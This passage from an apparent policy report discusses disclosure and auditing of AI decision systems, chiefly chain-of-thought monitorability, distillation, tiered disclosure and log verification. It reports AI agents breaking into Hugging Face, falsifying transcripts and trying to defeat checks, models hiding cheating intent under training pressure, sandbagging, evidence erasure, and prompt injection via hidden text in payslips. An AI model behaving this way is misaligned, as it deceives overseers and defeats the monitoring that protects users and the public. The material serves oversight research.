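**Access and architecture.** Access would go to governments, accredited researchers, verification organisations, or evaluators working inside the company. The other items on the list depend on this one, because nobody can reproduce a legibility or faithfulness score without the raw text. The July 2026 workshop version of the proposal covered only access to the reasoning. The November version added architecture specifications, since a model can keep writing a chain of thought while doing more of its reasoning outside it. These specifications could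 include a figure for opaque serial depth. Anthropic has said it would "generally seek" to share architectural information with evaluators when it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of leaks.

**Naturalness.** An AI grader, calibrated against human ratings, would score each text from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Google DeepMind already reports legibility this way. It describes the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as legible, though harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish evidence on legibility but define it differently. In October, OpenAI added plain-language "translations" to excerpts from its agents' reasoning in an incident report, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals. A breakdown of scores by task is more informative than the average, because a model whose reasoning is perfectly clear on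 90 percent of tasks and unintelligible on the hardest 10 percent would still average 3.6.

**Faithfulness.** Davies and Bearman ask for three kinds of test because a chain of thought can be unfaithful in different ways. The first changes a cue in the prompt, as with the address. The second alters the chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes as it should, which shows whether the model was using the text. The third rewords the text while keeping its meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording contained information that an ordinary reader would miss.

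No company reports all three. Anthropic publishes a score for unfaithful reasoning. Such reasoning appears consistently in its models but is declining in the more powerful ones. OpenAI reported that Astra was less faithful than its predecessor in some situations. Google DeepMind covers the subject in research papers but not systematically in its safety reports, and the audit still rates it "partial".

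Davies and Bearman would like developers to track controllability as well. OpenAI reported a substantial rise in controllability for Astra, and Anthropic reported a slight rise for Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind found no rise from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for reasoning length.

**Detection.** The developer would also disclose how the monitor it tested differs from the one it runs. All three companies publish detection results, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use a public test environment called LinuxArena, but there is no common benchmark or configuration. The proposed figure counts the harmful behaviour a monitor misses but not its false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every action would look perfect. Developers should report both misses and false alarms.

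**Uplift** is the increase in the share of harmful behaviour a monitor catches when it reads the reasoning as well as the actions. If a monitor catches 60 percent from actions alone and 85 percent with the reasoning, the uplift is 25 percentage points. The first system card to include such a comparison was OpenAI's for GPT-5.4 Thinking, in March 2026. Uplift can also be negative, because a model's excuses may mislead the monitor. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky 2026, Science News) reports on research into this problem. Davies and Bearman therefore want at least one of the test scenarios to contain biased reasoning.

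The two researchers conclude that reporting the full set of items is feasible, since at least one developer has reported every item. That holds only if partial reports count, because only uplift receives full marks in the audit. Even for uplift, the companies use different tasks and measures, so readers can't tell from the published figures whether reading Claude's reasoning helps more than reading Gemini's. The researchers had access only to public documents, and they recommend that someone with inside access repeat the audit.

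Publishing the numbers may not change much by itself. OpenAI reported Astra's decline in monitorability, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman acknowledge this, but argue that shared reporting would at least let each company see whether its competitors were making the same effort.

### Why keep the reasoning readable

Korbak and colleagues point out that models which exploit flaws in their training or follow malicious instructions on a website often write in their chain of thought that they are doing so. The chain of thought can also reveal that a test was broken, or that a model has bad goals it hasn't yet acted on. The researchers suggest that a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes harder to follow during training.

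Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind go further in an essay for the DeepMind Institute. According to Davies and Bearman's summary, the essay proposes that developers commit, possibly under regulation, to architectures that keep reasoning visible. Any developer who departed from this would have to show that monitoring hadn't suffered. With Astra, by contrast, outsiders had to argue that the architecture might have done harm.

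The industry's position is softer. In a January 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum recommends architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until researchers can learn as much from a model's internals. It qualifies this with "all else equal" and describes its recommendations as one consideration among many, so a company that expected a large gain in performance could depart from them without breaking any promise.

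There is also a legal argument, made by O'Keefe and Winter (2026) in *Suspicious Minds*, that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They start from a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The argument also applies to routine decisions, because whether a decision is lawful often depends on the reason for it. An agency may refuse our claimant for having too few insured weeks but not for living across the border. If there is no record of the system's reasons, or none that anyone can rely on, she will find it very hard to prove which reason led to the refusal.

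None of this is an argument for making the raw chain of thought public. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on that, and the Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend it. Both worry that a company that publishes its model's chain of thought will come under pressure to train the model to write more presentable text, which may reflect its reasoning less accurately.

### How far to rely on it

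Critics reply that a safeguard this easy to lose is a poor one to rely on. Developers can damage it without meaning to. Korbak and colleagues themselves explain that rewarding a model only for its final answers can still change its reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. Heavier training on results may also let the text drift from ordinary English. The UK institute sees no sign that the present decline will reverse by itself.

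Henry objects more fundamentally that a chain of thought is only the system's description of itself. METR found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the Hugging Face transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out more convincing forgeries. Henry would rather have investigators examine what the model computes. That would be an improvement, but he also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with the kind of long, complicated behaviour at issue here. Experts consulted for the UK institute's report *Loss of oversight* disagreed about whether latent reasoning will become dominant. Many of them thought that training models to be easier to oversee could eventually contribute much to oversight, though most such methods are at an early stage.

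Protecting the chain of thought could also rule out a better approach. Training a model's reasoning directly might make the model safer, even if the text then reflects what the model is doing somewhat less accurately. Korbak and colleagues consider this plausible, so they don't ask for an unconditional commitment to protecting the chain of thought.

The evidence supports using the chain of thought to find problems much more than to rule them out. If the chain of thought on a claim reads "address is abroad, so probably not entitled", the agency has good reason to stop and send the file to a person, whatever the average faithfulness score. If the text mentions only weeks, the agency has learned much less. A vendor can reasonably advertise that it reads every chain of thought for signs of trouble, but it shouldn't offer one without such signs to a tribunal as proof of why the claimant was refused.

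## Deciding what to withhold and from whom

The vendor of Version B holds the agents' votes, reasons and instructions, and perhaps some facts about the model's design. Publishing all of this would do some harm, but most of it would come from particular audiences. A competitor can copy a design and a claimant can tailor a file to it, while a court has no reason to do either. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) therefore ask what to disclose, to whom and when, not just whether to disclose.

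They also warn against taking a company's own account of the risks of disclosure at face value. The company bears the embarrassment and legal exposure, while most of the benefits go to other people, so it will tend to overstate the danger even if it means well.

### Trade secrets

The social argument for trade secrecy is that companies will invest less in new methods if rivals can copy them for free. The more a particular fact would help a rival, the stronger this argument is for withholding it.

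Some facts would help someone copying the system a lot, such as a model's training recipe, the way its loops share a cache, or the formula a router uses to choose between models. A depth figure such as "about 1.9 times Gemma 3 27B" would help much less, because it fits many combinations of layers and loops and leaves out the training that makes any of them work. An aggregation rule such as "three matching answers out of five decide" reveals almost nothing, since anyone could think of a majority vote.

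Even a vague disclosure can be valuable to competitors if it confirms that an expensive and uncertain approach works. Before September 2026, a company considering recurrent depth did not know whether it would work in a leading model. The reports about Astra partly answered that question, though they gave no layer counts. A developer can reasonably hesitate to be the first to reveal publicly that it uses a new kind of design, but it has a much weaker case for withholding this from an auditor who has agreed to confidentiality.

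Public contracts further weaken the case for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg point out that when an agency commissions a custom system, the price already covers development, so the vendor doesn't need secrecy to recoup the cost. Secrecy is easier to justify for an off-the-shelf product. Version B is probably a mixture, because the agency paid for the arrangement of five agents, but the underlying model is a product that its developer sells to many customers. The agency could insist on publishing the arrangement while accepting some secrecy about the model's layers.

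Secrets about decision systems can also last unusually long. A rival can normally buy a machine and take it apart, which trade secret law allows, so many industrial secrets eventually become known. But nobody can buy a benefits agency's decisions to study them, and each claimant sees only one. Some AI companies also forbid reverse engineering in their terms of use, as Baert found when testing Claude.

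The mildest way to withhold a fact is to publish a less precise version of it. A developer can give a depth ratio instead of a layer count, or explain that harder claims go to a stronger model without giving the formula that routes them. It can also patent a method, which makes the method public but stops rivals from using it for some years, or delay publication until it has profited from its lead.

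### Distillation

Developers have a more specific reason to hide raw reasoning, which is that it can aid distillation. In distillation, a company asks a strong model many questions and trains a cheaper model on the responses. If the responses include the chain of thought, the cheaper model can learn from the steps as well as the answers.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American AI models since at least late 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Their advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that the models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. CyberScoop reported that the companies allegedly spread their requests across many accounts and used proxies to get around regional restrictions. According to Just Security,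 disclosures earlier in the year had already named chain-of-thought processes as a target.

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless the next day. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide, including by American developers, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

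Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. Accounts differ on how much it has helped Chinese developers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, cites a US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

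Hiding a model's reasoning hinders simple attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a test in which researchers trained three small models on another model's solutions to school maths problems. One of them, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, scored 57.7 percent after training on the full reasoning and 5.2 percent after training on the final answers alone. Part of that gap may arise because training on answers alone presumably also teaches a model to stop writing out its working.

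More capable copiers can get around hidden reasoning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, 2026) showed that a model's answers and short summaries can be enough to improve another model's reasoning substantially. Reuters also found a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a version of Alibaba's Qwen, even though OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning.

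Hiding raw reasoning from ordinary customers therefore gives developers some protection, mostly against less capable copiers, but this is a poor reason to hide it from everyone else. Distillation usually takes thousands of examples, so the chain of thought behind one refusal is almost useless to a copier, and a tribunal that orders its release does the developer very little harm. An auditor who reads 10,000 chains of thought on the developer's own computers, and cannot copy them, poses only slightly more risk.

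Another option is to show customers a rewritten version of the reasoning. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a method meant to keep the text readable while making it less useful for training, and reports that it worked against models of up to 32 billion parameters trained to copy the original. The paper singles out "self-talk", the model's remarks to itself, as text that contains little reasoning, but a remark such as "hm, this payslip is unclear" may be the line that the case handler most needs.

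Stronger rewriting has other drawbacks. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) warns that its defence can make the reasoning less readable and the original model less accurate if developers apply it too strongly. The researchers didn't test it against copiers who paraphrase the text first. A vendor that displays rewritten reasoning should label it as rewritten.

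### Gaming and attacks

Agencies often object that people will cheat if they know how a decision works. Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as behaviour that makes people look more eligible than they are. They argue that a disclosure can seriously increase it only if four conditions hold:

1. The system relies on a stand-in for what it really wants to know, and the stand-in is loose enough to leave room for cheating.
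2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change about themselves or their claims.
3. The change costs them less than they would gain.
4. The change makes them look more eligible without making them so.

One of their examples is a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If its software looks for a single ten-hour stint of volunteering, applicants who know the rule can easily fake devotion. If it looks for ten hours a week over five years, the charity can safely publish the rule, because hardly anyone would do that much just to get the job.

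Most facts about Version B fail the second condition. Claimants can't change the number of agents, what the agents read or how the program counts their votes. The 26-week rule is already public, and someone who works two more weeks to meet it has become eligible. Even disclosing that the system wrongly marks down foreign addresses might do little harm. An eligible claimant who responded by giving her sister's local address would get the decision she was due, though she might break another rule. Cofone and Strandburg call this kind of response "error correction" and count it as a benefit of disclosure.

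Other facts meet all four conditions. Suppose the software sends a claim to a person only when the payslips and tax records differ by more than two weeks. Anyone who knows this can add two weeks to a claim with little risk. The agency should withhold that threshold from the public but share it with its auditor. It could also check some claims at random, which claimants would find hard to evade even when they know about it.

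Knowing the process can also help someone attack the system. For example, a dishonest claimant could hide an instruction to the AI in a scanned payslip, which is easier if they know the agents' exact instructions. If all five agents run on the same open-weight model, an attacker could download it and practise on it. The vote would then offer little protection, because a trick that works on one agent will probably work on the others.

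Keeping the model's name secret is a bad answer to this, because names tend to leak and outsiders need them to find the right test results. The vendor would do better to screen files for hidden text and to withhold the exact instructions and safeguard thresholds, which Schmalbach's route receipt also leaves out.

Public descriptions of monitoring can end up in the training data of the models that developers are trying to monitor. Mowshowitz listed this among the possible causes of Astra's decline in monitorability. This risk is a reason to publish how well a monitor performs but keep its exact prompts confidential.

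### Pressure to make the reasoning look good

Showing people a chain of thought can change what later models write. Suppose the benefits system displays its reasoning, and a claimant's lawyer finds the words "foreign address, looks suspicious". Newspapers report it, and the developer's quickest way to prevent a repeat is to penalise such remarks during training. The text might then mention only weeks, whether or not the address still influences the decision.

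Displaying a model's chain of thought could plausibly lead companies to put training pressure on it, but there is little direct evidence that this happens. There is better evidence about the effects of such training. The OpenAI team led by Baker, which caught models cheating on coding tasks in 2025, also tried penalising a model for thoughts about cheating. With enough of this training, the model often still cheated but hid its intention. Many AI companies say they intend to avoid putting too much training pressure on the chain of thought, but several have reported training on it by accident, according to an essay by a METR employee on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

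A developer can reduce the pressure by having a separate model write the summary that users see, then training that model to be polite and clear without touching the underlying reasoning. The developer should also keep users' ratings of the summary out of the reasoning model's training. Summaries can leave out doubts, so someone with access to the raw reasoning needs to compare the two regularly.

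Releasing raw text in appeals would bring back some of the pressure, since the most embarrassing cases are the most likely to reach a tribunal. That seems worth accepting, because a claimant with a serious case needs the best evidence available. The developer should also state whether it has trained the model on its reasoning text, so that the tribunal knows how much weight to give that text.

### Overload and the "Catch-22"

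A disclosure can also fail by containing too much. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* is based on interviews with 13 people at one large technology company who had built multi-agent tools and used them at work. Eight had technical jobs, and five had other jobs such as product management and design.

The developers wanted different things from transparency. One wanted to know what each agent knew at every moment, because an error could enter at any point. Another thought a clear account of how the system works, with its pros and cons, would serve users better. A third said that companies list everything a product can do but very rarely what it can't. The researchers conclude that details meant for developers may overwhelm users, while summaries written for users may leave out what an auditor needs.

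The "Catch-22" in the title is a different conflict. One participant considered transparency essential to trust, but said potential customers first want proof that the system works. Customers may therefore not ask for transparency until they already depend on the product. Another said people usually don't care until it becomes relevant to them.

If a benefits agency's vendor didn't build the system to save the agents' first answers, nobody can recover them when a claimant appeals two years later. The agency should therefore put its logging requirements in the purchase contract, even if nobody there expects to read the logs.

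This is a small study of what people at one company think. It didn't test whether extra detail confuses anyone, and no benefits claimants took part, so it can't show how much information is too much for them.

Overload is easier to deal with than the other drawbacks, because the agency can solve most of it through presentation. It can show the case handler one sentence about the vote and let them open a page of explanation, then the complete log. Someone who wants to investigate can go straight to the point where the agents disagreed. Overload is a reason to leave the log off the first screen, but it doesn't justify refusing it to an auditor who asks for it.

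### The case for showing everyone nearly everything

The boldest proposal for openness is part of Plan A, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, under which the United States and China would jointly regulate the development of the most advanced AI. Its central mechanism is "total research transparency", which means roughly that anyone could see whatever a researcher at an AI company can see, including training code and architecture, and could run the same experiments. The main exceptions are the models' trained parameters and customers' data.

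The METR employee's essay supports the idea with an example from METR's own risk assessment. METR had to show in advance how each of its questions to companies related to the risk of misaligned AI. It could ask whether their models reasoned in "neuralese", and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all stated that they didn't use architectures that allowed this. But METR couldn't ask them to describe their training in detail, though the answers might have revealed problems nobody had thought of. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

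Such answers also depend on wording, as with "recurrent" in the dispute over Astra. A researcher who can look at the design doesn't have to rely on the company's choice of words.

Openness could also weaken the incentive to build models that are hard to monitor. A company that finds that an unreadable form of reasoning improves performance can keep its advantage by keeping the method secret. If every rival could see the method at once, they could copy it, and the company would have made its model harder to monitor without gaining a lasting lead.

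### The case for restriction

The best argument for restriction is that a company can release a withheld fact later but can't take back a published one. If a training method makes dangerous systems cheap to build, publishing it helps everyone who wants to build them, including groups outside any agreement. The METR employee also concedes that total transparency would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the United States' lead over China. Companies might also avoid research into their models' failures if they knew everyone would see the results.

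Most of this debate concerns a handful of companies under a treaty that doesn't exist. A company that adopted the policy alone would hand its work to rivals and get nothing in return. A benefits agency needs far less disclosure, but, as in the proposal, its auditor should be able to ask open-ended questions and follow up on the answers instead of filling in a form that the vendor has approved.

### Confidential access and tiers

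Confidential access lets a few people see sensitive facts while the public sees only their conclusions. In the arrangements Cofone and Strandburg describe, an independent auditor or expert regulator can examine the system, a court can limit disclosure to the parties' lawyers and experts, and approved researchers can run certain tests under agreed restrictions. They also cite a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on an automated credit check. Under that ruling, a company that refuses to explain a decision because of trade secrets must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

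The public then has to trust the people with access, who may have interests of their own. An auditor may go easy on a vendor that pays its fees. A government regulator is a less obvious choice for supervising another part of government than for supervising a private company. Secrecy also makes experts' work harder. The companies that worked with METR could redact what they had shared, and for months only a tiny group inside METR could discuss all the evidence. In a separate exercise, one employee spent three weeks testing a company's systems from the inside and had to avoid revealing anything to his own manager.

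Tiered disclosure gives the public everything that would do little harm if published and gives smaller groups the rest. It suits most decision systems best, but a vendor can abuse it by putting every awkward fact in the confidential tier. For each item it withholds from the public, the vendor should have to state what harm publication would cause, who would cause it, and why publishing a less precise version wouldn't avoid it.

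Cofone and Strandburg would start the public tier with the distribution of decisions across groups and the types of error the system makes. Suppose Version B is right on 93 percent of 1,000 past claims. The 70 errors could be 60 eligible people refused and 10 ineligible people paid, or the reverse, and the accuracy figure would be the same. They argue that society almost certainly loses more by refusing food stamps to a family that needs them than by giving them to one that doesn't. By the same reasoning, an agency with 60 wrongful refusals should have to justify the imbalance. If it can't, it should have to release more about the design.

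An agency may say it doesn't know its error rates because nobody has established the right answer for every claim. Cofone and Strandburg consider not knowing them a warning sign, and suggest estimating them by reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly. They also see no legitimate reason to worry that publishing error rates would help people game the system. This is nearly right, but a very detailed breakdown could show dishonest claimants which false claims usually get approved, so perhaps only auditors should see the most detailed figures.

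### Who should see what in Version B

Under these tiers, courts hearing cases about the benefits agency could get the same level of detail as auditors, but only for the claim in front of them, and under a confidentiality order where necessary.

| Fact | Public | Claimant | Auditors and regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' tasks, contact and aggregation rule | Full description | The same, in plain words | Full description and the code that counts votes |
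| Models | Exact versions in normal use | Versions that handled her claim, including Agent 3's substitute | Route receipts for all claims |
| Opaque serial depth | Ratio to a public model, with the method | The same, if she wants it | The design details behind the ratio, from the developer |
| Errors | Wrongful refusals and approvals, by group | The same, with figures for claims involving overlapping jobs | Results for every test claim |
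| Votes and dissent | How often the agents disagree | All five agents' first and final answers, with the disputed weeks | All answers and reasons, for a large sample of claims |
| Chain of thought | None from real claims | A labelled summary, and the raw text on appeal | Raw text and summaries side by side |
| Agents' instructions | A description | A description, and the exact text through her lawyer on appeal | Exact text and earlier versions |
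| Safeguards and fraud checks | Their purpose | Whether one affected her claim | Exact thresholds |
| Claim files | None | Her own | A sample, without names where possible |

The vendor may be unable to supply everything in the table. If the model's developer provides only summaries of the reasoning, the vendor has no raw text to give a tribunal. It can negotiate access for appeals, or choose an open-weight model and store the reasoning itself. If it can do neither, it should tell the agency before the purchase that the raw text will not be available.

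When the vendor withholds something, it should note the omission in the disclosure and give the reason. A note such as "Fraud threshold withheld from the public; auditor has it" is much more useful than silence, because the claimant's lawyer then knows what to ask the tribunal to examine.

Knowing which two weeks the agents disagreed about helps the claimant most, because she can respond with a payslip. It is also one of the least sensitive facts in the table, since telling her gives competitors nothing to copy.

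## Checking that a disclosure is true

The vendor of Version B could fill in every row of that table and still include false entries, either deliberately or by mistake. An outsider can catch some of them from the published figures alone. Finding the rest takes increasing access, first to the product, then to the logs, then to the staff, and finally to the code and training records.

### What vendors write when nobody checks

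In the United States, the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public-sector organisations, asks AI vendors to fill in a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets for how much information they contained. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for. On training data, 22 of the 39 got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". On performance, 21 vendors gave no results, although 18 of them mentioned some kind of measure. One vendor reported 90 percent accuracy "based on internal testing". No vendor had used a public dataset, so buyers couldn't repeat any of the tests.

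The coalition publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable register. Several vendors told the researchers they saw the form partly as marketing, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". The coalition mainly reviews whether a form is complete, not whether it is accurate. Kuehnert and colleagues didn't check accuracy either, so their study is evidence that unchecked disclosures are thin, but not evidence that they are false.

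They think the forms work better as the start of a conversation. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An agency can then ask who the reviewers are, what they see and how often they overrule the system. A vendor with a real process should be able to answer quickly.

### Checking the figures against one another

The vendor of Version B reported that its best single agent was right on 88 percent of 1,000 claims, that the vote was right on 93 percent, and that the correlation between two agents' errors was 0.5. A reader with no access at all can test whether these figures fit together. Suppose all five agents are as good as the best one:

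- Each agent is wrong on 120 claims, which makes 600 wrong answers.
- By the earlier formula for shared errors, any two agents are both wrong on 0.12² + 0.5 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 6.7 percent of claims, or about 67. Five agents form ten pairs, so there are about 672 shared errors to account for.
- If exactly two agents are wrong on a claim, it contains one shared error and the vote still comes out right. If all five are wrong, it contains ten and the vote is wrong.
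- The vote therefore does best when all five agents are wrong on about 50 claims and exactly two are wrong on another 176. That accounts for both totals.

So the vote can't be right on more than about 95 percent of claims. The vendor's figure of 93 percent is possible, but if the vendor had advertised 97 percent, at least one of its figures would be wrong. Passing this check proves little, because a vendor could make up three consistent figures.

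### Testing through the product

An agency can check accuracy directly by reserving some settled claims that the vendor has never seen and testing the system on them. Suppose the system gets 170 of 200 right, or 85 percent. If the advertised accuracy of 93 percent held for these claims, the system would nearly always get between 179 and 193 right. The agency can conclude that the system does worse on its claims than the vendor advertised, possibly because they are harder.

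Tests like this can't confirm how the system is built. The vendor could quietly replace the five agents with one good model, and the accuracy might not change.

They also fail if the vendor recognises the test claims. An agency can mix test claims in with live ones, but evaluators of leading models have a harder problem because they normally have to send their questions to the developer's computers in readable form. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a way round this that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tried with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in August 2026. The model and AVERI's encrypted questions went into an enclave, a sealed computing environment that can prove which code it is running, which kept Google from reading the questions and AVERI from copying the model.

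The trial still required some trust in Google, because AVERI couldn't inspect all the code and Google's own services signed and verified the proof of what was running. The partners published the method but no safety score. They reported that the method added less than 5 percent to the computing required, and that most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

### Working from logs

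After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the quality of its evidence. The three had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't question the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on OpenAI to supply the data they asked for.

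OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search can miss agents that behaved in ways nobody thought to look for. In their drafts, the investigators pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much larger set.

They then tested that set against a separate record by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript in which each was written. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that they could see a bit over 90 percent of the activity.

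An auditor of Version B could use this method with little effort by drawing 100 refusal letters from the agency's files and asking the vendor for the log behind each. A sample drawn from the vendor's list of logged claims would not reveal missing logs. If the vendor can find only 92 logs, the auditor needs to know what happened to the other eight before relying on any statistic from the logs.

OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It defined the period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the material the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives this later period. The agreement covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI published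 its own report the same day, but METR hadn't seen it beforehand, so readers shouldn't treat either report as confirming the other.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the raw reasoning. The first page of the published investigation states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Every redacted audit should include a statement like that, because it tells readers whether the missing material could change the result.

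METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Using AI to read the logs

Three people couldn't read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 worth of it, or roughly $300 per transcript. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check.

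Some of the readers' work was wrong. One reader missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators asked another reader to review that case, it replied that the third reader might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the act.

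METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. This was a possible concern because about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were also running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no sign that their AI readers had lied, but weren't confident they would have caught a lie.

Better evidence on AI readers comes from testing them on transcripts that people have already labelled. Hall and Thompson (2026) tested several models this way in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* With false alarms on 5 percent of innocent transcripts, the best readers caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on a task and about 80 percent of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Most of the sandbagging was staged, so natural cases might be harder or easier to spot.

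Those are good results, but they leave an auditor with a lot of work when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. The AI reader flags 80 of them and misses the other 20. It also flags 495 transcripts that contain none, so about one flag in seven is correct. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI readers are very useful for estimating how common a problem is, but not for audits that must catch nearly every case.

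An auditor who knows the two error rates can work backwards from the 575 flags to get the correct estimate, (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 1 percent. But if the true false-alarm rate is 6 percent and the auditor still assumes 5, the same calculation gives 2.3 percent, more than double the real figure. The auditor of Version B should therefore read a random sample of claims by hand as well as the flagged ones, and should use a reader from a different model family than the agents.

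### Records that someone can erase

The agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts, and the cases METR found were easy to spot. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses the incident to motivate an economic model of audits in which the AI agent can hide what it did.

A standard result from the economics of crime is that a penalty deters misconduct if the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain. If an agent would gain 10 points from cheating and its developer audits one run in 100, any penalty above 1,000 points deters it, because 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Rare checks often fail with people because they can't pay unlimited fines, but a developer writes the agent's training objective and can make the penalty as large as it likes.

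This works only if the evidence survives and the agent can't find out in advance which runs the developer will audit. Suppose the agent can erase all the evidence at a cost of 4 points. Cheating then earns it 6 points whatever the penalty, and raising the penalty to a million changes nothing. The developer has to make erasing harder or cheating less attractive. If the agent earns 7 points for stopping and reporting that the task is impossible, it no longer has a reason to cheat. (The numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows the model.)

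That last remedy is relevant to the Hugging Face case, in which many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that an agent that gets credit only for finishing has nothing to lose on such a task if the worst penalty is losing that credit.

In Gans and Holden's model, more auditing deters some agents, but those that still cheat put more effort into hiding it. If a vendor doubles its audits and then reports fewer detected violations, readers can't tell from the count alone whether there were fewer violations or they were better hidden. The model is theoretical, and nobody knows how closely real AI models weigh penalties in this way. Still, the agents at OpenAI expected a check on how they had got their answers, and this led many of them to look for ways to defeat it, even though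 OpenAI wasn't running one.

A disclosure about logging should therefore state where the logs are kept and who can change them, including whether the agents can. One safeguard is to have several parties keep records. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, has every participant in a transaction write its own record, with independent logging as an option. In Version B, the model's provider, the vendor and the agency would each record part of what happened. If the vendor altered its log, it would no longer match the other two.

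### Verifying depth without seeing the design

Logs don't help outsiders check a claim about opaque serial depth, and the details that would settle it are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Redwood Research's September 2026 proposal tries to get around this problem by asking AI companies for three things.

The first is a regular depth report, verified by an outside evaluator and covering internal models as well as public ones. It would give the largest depth among models in real use and the depth of the models that staff use most. Both figures could be expressed as multiples of an open-weight model's depth, calculated with the same published method. The company should also say whether its agents exchange internal numbers or store memories in that form. Depth figures alone might not reveal this, because agents that share parts of their caches might communicate unseen while adding very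 little depth.

Companies would also share their evidence on how well their models can be monitored. Outside experts would see the full results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets. Redwood suggests doing this about every six months, and perhaps whenever a new method makes a model significantly deeper. Some of the evidence would come from stress tests in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Testers would start with a simple instruction, then improve it, and then train the model to evade the monitor. The training guards against a model that deliberately does badly on the test.

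Finally, each company would publish an architecture policy explaining which designs it thinks could make models harder to monitor, what evidence would show that such a design was acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood would also like to know roughly how much of a company's research effort goes into such designs, so that debate can start before the models exist.

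Redwood thinks interviews with employees could be enough to check a disclosure, if employees also have a way to tell the evaluator when a statement is false. The evaluator wouldn't have to see any architecture. Suppose a developer reports a depth 1.9 times that of Gemma 3 27B. The evaluator could ask engineers from different teams, separately, whether the figure covers a whole answer, whether the loops share a cache, and whether any model in regular use is deeper. The engineers can answer these questions without revealing how many layers the model has.

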